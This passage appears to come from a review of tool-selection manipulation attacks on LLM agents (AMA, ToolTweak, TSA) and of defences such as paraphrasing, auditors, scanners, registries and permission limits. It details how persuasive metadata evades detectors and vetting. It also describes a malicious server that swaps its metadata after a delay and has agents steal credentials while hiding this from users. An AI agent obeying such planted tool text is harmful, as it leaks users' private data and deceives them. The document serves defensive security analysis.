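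Task completion under AMA fell by only 0.5 to 5 points when the researchers added Refuge. An operator could reasonably use such a warning as one of several defences, even though it fails against a well-informed attacker.

Neither defence did much against AMA combined with a command. With Rewrite and Refuge both on, ASR stayed between 91 and 98% across all models and both settings. The main results do not include AMA alone against the two defences together. They also omit the command alone against Refuge, so it is unclear whether the warning works better on open commands than on persuasive descriptions.

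### The MCP condition

Mo and colleagues also tested AMA on agents that called tools through MCP, and concluded that the protocol offers limited protection. There was little reason to expect more, because under MCP the model still chooses tools based on text written by their publishers.

ASR under MCP was 81 to 88% in the targeted setting and 20 to 75% in the untargeted one. According to the paper, MCP gives moderate protection to the more cautious models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5, and is largely ineffective for Gemma and LLaMA. The figures with and without MCP do not support this. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points in the targeted setting and 3 in the untargeted one. Its untargeted rate under MCP is low mainly because it was already low without MCP. The largest targeted reductions were 11 points for Gemma and 9 for LLaMA, and the largest untargeted reduction was 18 points,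 for LLaMA.

Even where MCP reduced the attack's success rate, it may not have protected the agent. With MCP, the task completion rates of LLaMA and Qwen-2.5 equal their attack success rates in both settings. In the untargeted setting, Qwen-2.5 completed 85.10% of tasks without MCP and 27.33% with it, which is also the share of runs in which it called the malicious tool. If these are the same runs, the agent never completed a task with the normal tools alone. Perhaps many tool calls failed in this set-up, which would lower both rates without making the agent any better at avoiding malicious tools. Whatever the cause, the impact on the user's task was far from negligible.

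### The auditor and the call for defences at execution

The final version adds an auditor, a separate check that inspects tools for signs of malice. Its abstract lists auditor-based detection among the defences that AMA withstands but gives no detection rate. The machine-written summary of Mo and colleagues' paper gives a rate of about 55%. That figure is doubtful because the same summary misreports another defence result. It presents Rewrite's reduction of 5 to 26 points as a result against AMA, when it was against the Injected Attack.

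If the auditor did catch 55% of malicious tools, it would hinder an attacker who had only one attempt. An attacker who published three versions would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the auditor, if it judged each one independently. The auditor's usefulness also depends on how many honest tools it flags. Other detectors have done worse on AMA, and nearly all of those tested by Dai and colleagues flagged none of its descriptions.

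Mo and colleagues conclude from these results that agents need execution-level defences as well as prompt warnings and metadata audits. They leave developing these defences to future work, along with stronger tool verification and protection for multi-agent systems. Their leakage figures support the conclusion: agents handed over almost all the requested data once they had picked the malicious tool, so a control applied after that point could still prevent most of the loss. For example, the software that forwards tool calls could block a home address from being sent to a weather service that needs only a city name.

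## Independent tests and further defences, October 2025 to December 2026

The original study did not establish how often attractive metadata leads an agent to call a tool instead of a competing one. Two later studies measured this directly, one with a similar attack and one with AMA itself.

### ToolTweak and the fixed suffix

Sneh and colleagues released ToolTweak in October 2025. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, and took five interchangeable tools for each from ToolBench. An agent with no preference would pick each tool 20% of the time. For each tool they ran 100 queries, shuffled the order of the tools and counted only the first one the agent called. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the average selection rate for the attacker's tool ranged from 34% (Llama 3.1) to 82% (DeepSeek).

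They also tried a fixed suffix, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, which praises the tool, lists endorsements and asks agents to call it whenever possible. The suffix did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak was scored on its best round for each tool, which favoured it by counting lucky measurements. A fixed suffix can therefore work as well as a search when the agent is undefended.

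The search helps an attacker more once the agent has a defence. Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model paraphrase every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. They also ran ToolTweak's search against the defended agent, so that the attack could adapt to the defence. The table gives selection rates in per cent.

| Model | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak, adapted | Suffix | Suffix, paraphrased |
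|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 89.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 32.7 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Gemini, Grok and Llama. ToolTweak kept more of its advantage than the suffix did on every model. The adapted version recovered about a third of the loss on DeepSeek and all of it on Llama and Qwen.

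One reason is that a neutral paraphrase must keep factual content. It would delete a claim that SkyReport is the best weather tool, but it would probably keep a false claim that SkyReport draws on more stations than its rivals, because that looks like factual information. The defence also left tool names unchanged. In a separate test with two identical tools numbered 1 and 2, Qwen2.5-7B chose number 1 72.6% of the time after the researchers cancelled out the effect of order.

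Perplexity filtering did not work against ToolTweak. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a high value can expose the garbled strings that some attacks produce. ToolTweak's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the human-written originals, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. But the attack descriptions were much longer, and length and perplexity together separated them from the originals fairly well. Sneh and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier could use both. They add that stronger versions would amount to detecting AI-written text, which attackers can learn to evade. Such a detector would also flag documentation that honest developers write with a language model.

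### The October 2026 re-test of AMA

Dai and colleagues ran AMA's original code in a stricter test. They drew tasks from MetaTool and from TSABench, their own collection based on 144 tools from real MCP servers. Each agent saw ten tools, including one legitimate tool that fitted the query and AMA's imitation of it, and was told to choose only one. ASR was the share of test queries on which the agent picked the malicious tool instead of the legitimate tool it imitated.

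| Model | ASR on TSABench (%) | ASR on MetaTool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.05 | 53.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 77.30 | 59.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.79 | 55.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.76 | 51.06 |
| GPT-5 | 67.38 | 63.83 |

Doubling the number of tools to 20 lowered Llama's rates by less than two percentage points. For tasks that need several tools, the attack success rate was about 43% on both MetaTool and MCP-Atlas, a set of human-written tasks for real MCP servers.

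These figures are well below the 81 to 95% in the original 2025 study, but the two are not directly comparable. The original study counted any call to AMA's tool as a success, while this one required the agent to choose that tool over one particular competitor. The tasks and most of the models also differed. The lower rate on Llama-3.3-70B, which both studies used, therefore does not show that the original rates were exaggerated.

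Against Llama, AMA did far better than chance on TSABench but perhaps little better on MetaTool. Without an attack, Llama picked the right tool for 81.7% of TSABench queries and 91.3% of MetaTool queries. If a plain duplicate of the right tool took half of those calls by chance, it would score about 41% and 46%. AMA scored 73% on TSABench, but its 54% on MetaTool is only 8 points above the chance rate. The margin of error is probably 7 or 8 points, because AMA's scores in the table all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 141, which suggests that each rests on 141 queries. The study didn't test a plain duplicate as a control, so the chance rates are rough estimates.

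The re-test also has a competitor's bias, because Dai and colleagues were introducing their own attack, TSA. On the four models that played no part in the optimization, TSA averaged 81.91%, compared with 64.72% for AMA. TSABench had only seven training queries per tool, so each query moves the measured invocation probability by 14 points, which leaves little information to guide AMA's search.

AMA transferred well between models, which agrees with Liu's account. When Dai and colleagues moved from Llama to other models on TSABench, AMA fell by no more than 6 points, while ToolHijacker fell by up to 33.

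Newer or more capable models do not seem to be generally safer. Qwen3.8, from 2026, did about as badly as Llama-3.3, from 2024. GPT-5 was the least vulnerable of the five on TSABench and the most vulnerable on MetaTool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten models against 12 types of attack and found that stronger models were more vulnerable because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. One of the attacks resembles a crude AMA: it adds a line of praise to the tool's description and a parameter that the task does not need. The study's highest success rate, 75.83%, covers the whole range of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well this one works.

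### Three criticisms, and how visible the attack is

Dai and colleagues make three criticisms of AMA. The first is that its search uses only the overall selection rate. The search records the same failure whether the agent picks the legitimate tool, picks an irrelevant tool or calls no tool, so the generator gets no information about what to change. This is a fair description of the algorithm and may explain part of the gap between AMA and TSA.

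Their second criticism, that AMA has no explicit goal of looking harmless, is also true, but their results suggest that this matters little. They asked 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). AMA's descriptions had an average rank of 3.81 and genuine ones 4.03, which was not a statistically significant difference. ToolHijacker's descriptions, which contain open commands, averaged 2.68. With only 20 sets, the test could have missed a small difference between AMA's descriptions and genuine ones, but a user glancing at a description would probably not notice it.

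Automated detectors did no better. Dai and colleagues tested five, including the scanners MCP-Scanner, MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard, on two sets of descriptions. Nine of the ten detection rates for AMA were zero, and the other was 2.12%, apparently one description out of 47. The three scanners caught every description with an IMPORTANT tag, so they work against the attacks they were built for. The researchers dropped a sixth detector, PromptLocate, because it flagged every harmless description as malicious. They had built no working malicious tools, however, so the detectors had no stolen data or suspicious code to find. A scanner that compared a tool's parameters with its stated purpose might do better against a version of AMA that asks for private data.

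The third criticism is weak transfer between domains, which Liu also reports. This is a limited obstacle in practice because an attacker who knows what the tool is supposed to do can run a separate search for each domain.

### Checks and rules at the catalogue

Because a tool's metadata shows so little sign of an attack, other defences check who publishes the tool, who approves it and what it receives. None of the tests described below used AMA against these defences.

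The official MCP Registry checks publishers' identities but does little other screening. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name, and the registry leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, including servers whose marketing copy is unrelated to their function, but they keep servers that duplicate others. Under this policy, a malicious SkyReport that returned real forecasts would not be spam, and it would count as malware only after somebody discovered what it did with users' data. Other catalogues may be no stricter. According to CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments*,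 a security company's report, nine of 11 public registries accepted a malicious test server without review.

Some catalogues inspect the code. Docker ties servers in its MCP catalogue to a reviewed version and has two AI systems, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, examine each proposed update before accepting it. This could expose a program that secretly copies files, but is less likely to expose a tool that sends its parameters to the publisher's own service, since many legitimate tools work that way and reviewers cannot see what the service then does with the data.

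Digital signatures show who published a tool description and whether anyone has changed it since, which helps against impersonation and changes made after approval. They don't address AMA, because the signature would be valid if the attacker published under a real account and left the description unchanged.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, combined such integrity checks with a second model that vets descriptions and with restrictions while the agent runs. On GPT-5.3 and two other models, unsafe tool calls fell from as many as 36% of trials to 15%. Some of their attacks were fairly subtle, such as a weather tool whose description suggests including user context "for accuracy". That wording still asks for data, which the vetting model can detect, whereas AMA can put the request in the parameter schema and leave it out of the description.

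OpenAI has gone furthest in banning the manipulation itself. Its *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for the ChatGPT directory, forbid descriptions and other model-readable text meant to influence which plugin the model selects. They also forbid unverifiable claims and promotional words such as "best" or "official" in tool names, and they require developers to verify their identity. OpenAI already had the rule against influencing selection in spring 2026, when it called plugins "apps".

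The rule covers AMA in principle, but a reviewer would struggle to apply it. The AMA description for a knowledge-graph tool in *Spoofing the Toolbox* lists the kinds of relationship the tool supports and the fields where it is useful, much as good documentation would. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a defence against a different kind of poisoned description, points out that honest developers also optimize their text so that agents find their tools. A ban can remove the boastful suffix that was so effective in the ToolTweak tests, but a reviewer cannot easily tell a description written to inform from one that a search selected because it leads agents to choose the tool.

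### Asking the user, and limiting the choice

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. Clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional labels, such as one marking the tool as read-only) as untrusted unless they trust the server, but there is no rule against persuasive names or descriptions.

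How well confirmation works depends on what the user sees. The coding agent Cline displays the server, the tool and its description. Dai and colleagues think users could plausibly spot an explicit command in the description and decline. Judging by the ranking test, AMA's description gives no such clue. Showing the inputs would reveal more, because a user might wonder why a request for tomorrow's weather contains a date of birth. This only works if people read the prompt, and someone who approves dozens of calls a day may soon stop reading it.

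A closed list of approved tools prevents an agent from choosing any other tool, because the agent never sees the others. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that in business workspaces an administrator has to add a custom MCP app, and each user must then link an account before using it. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, cites GitHub's set-up, in which a gateway controls which tools an agent can see. A closed list is probably the most dependable protection against AMA for an organization that needs only a few tools. However, the agent can no longer find new tools in open catalogues, and the decision moves to an administrator who reads the same metadata. Dai and colleagues also note that attackers have got around similar lists in software package management.

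### Permissions and the data a tool receives

Several defences assume that a malicious tool can be detected when it runs. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, MindGuard, which is designed for tool poisoning, where a tool's description makes the agent misuse a different, trusted tool. MindGuard examines the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate how much each part of the input contributes to the output. If a tool that the agent is not calling strongly influences the call, MindGuard raises an alarm. Its average precision in detecting poisoned calls was 94 to 99%. It needs access to the model's internals, so it suits model providers and people who run open models themselves.

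MindGuard would not flag AMA, because the tool that influences the decision is also the tool that the agent calls, just as it is when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the execution of malicious tools out of scope. They assume that malicious servers usually lack permission for high-risk operations and that conventional permission systems readily detect such behaviour.

That is reasonable for a weather tool that tries to read a password file, but it does not fit AMA, whose tool needs no special permission. The agent makes a correctly formatted call to an approved tool that suits the task, and supplies the private data itself as parameters. A system that checks only whether the agent may call SkyReport would let the call through.

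A useful permission system would have to control what data SkyReport may receive. Under OpenAI's guidelines, tools must request only the minimum they need, with no "just in case" fields, and must not request precise addresses, payment card details, health information or passwords. Even a city name should normally come from the ChatGPT application, not from a field in the tool's schema. These rules are easier to enforce than the ban on steering because a reviewer can compare the requested fields with the tool's purpose without judging whether the description is too flattering.

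Software can also apply limits while the agent is working. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) stress that the risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers. They quote a proposal to label tools that read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out, and to block any session that would combine all three. An agent that had just opened the user's medical file would then need approval to call an outside weather service. Someone other than the tool's publisher would have to supply the labels, because an attacker could leave them off.

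Limits on data work best when the task needs little of it. A portfolio manager needs to know the client's holdings and a medical tool needs to know the symptoms, so an attacker who targets finance or medicine can justify asking for sensitive data. Free-text fields are also hard to limit, since a search query may contain private details. Limits on data don't stop an attacker who only wants the fees that would have gone to CityWeather, because that attack needs no extra data.

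### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have already used tool metadata against agents, though apparently not in the way AMA does. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes a malicious MCP server that offered two harmless tools for formatting and summarizing text. After a client had made three calls, the server replaced its metadata with instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A brief security check would have ended before the third call and so missed the change. On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account proposed adding the server, or related files and listings, to 23 unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. None of the proposals had been accepted when Fogel reviewed them.

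Deadbugz relied on commands and a delay, not on being chosen over other tools. It also broke the July specification, which forbids servers from changing their tool list as a side effect of other requests. Fogel advises clients to store a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and to ask the user again if it changes. This check would expose Deadbugz at the third call but would not help against AMA, whose metadata can stay the same.

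The same report describes postmark-mcp, a counterfeit email package from 2025 that gained users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing mail. The case shows that people do install malicious tools that appear to work, which the laboratory studies of AMA assume. The lack of a documented AMA attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because the victim would have a working tool, an unchanged description and a correct answer, and so little reason to investigate.
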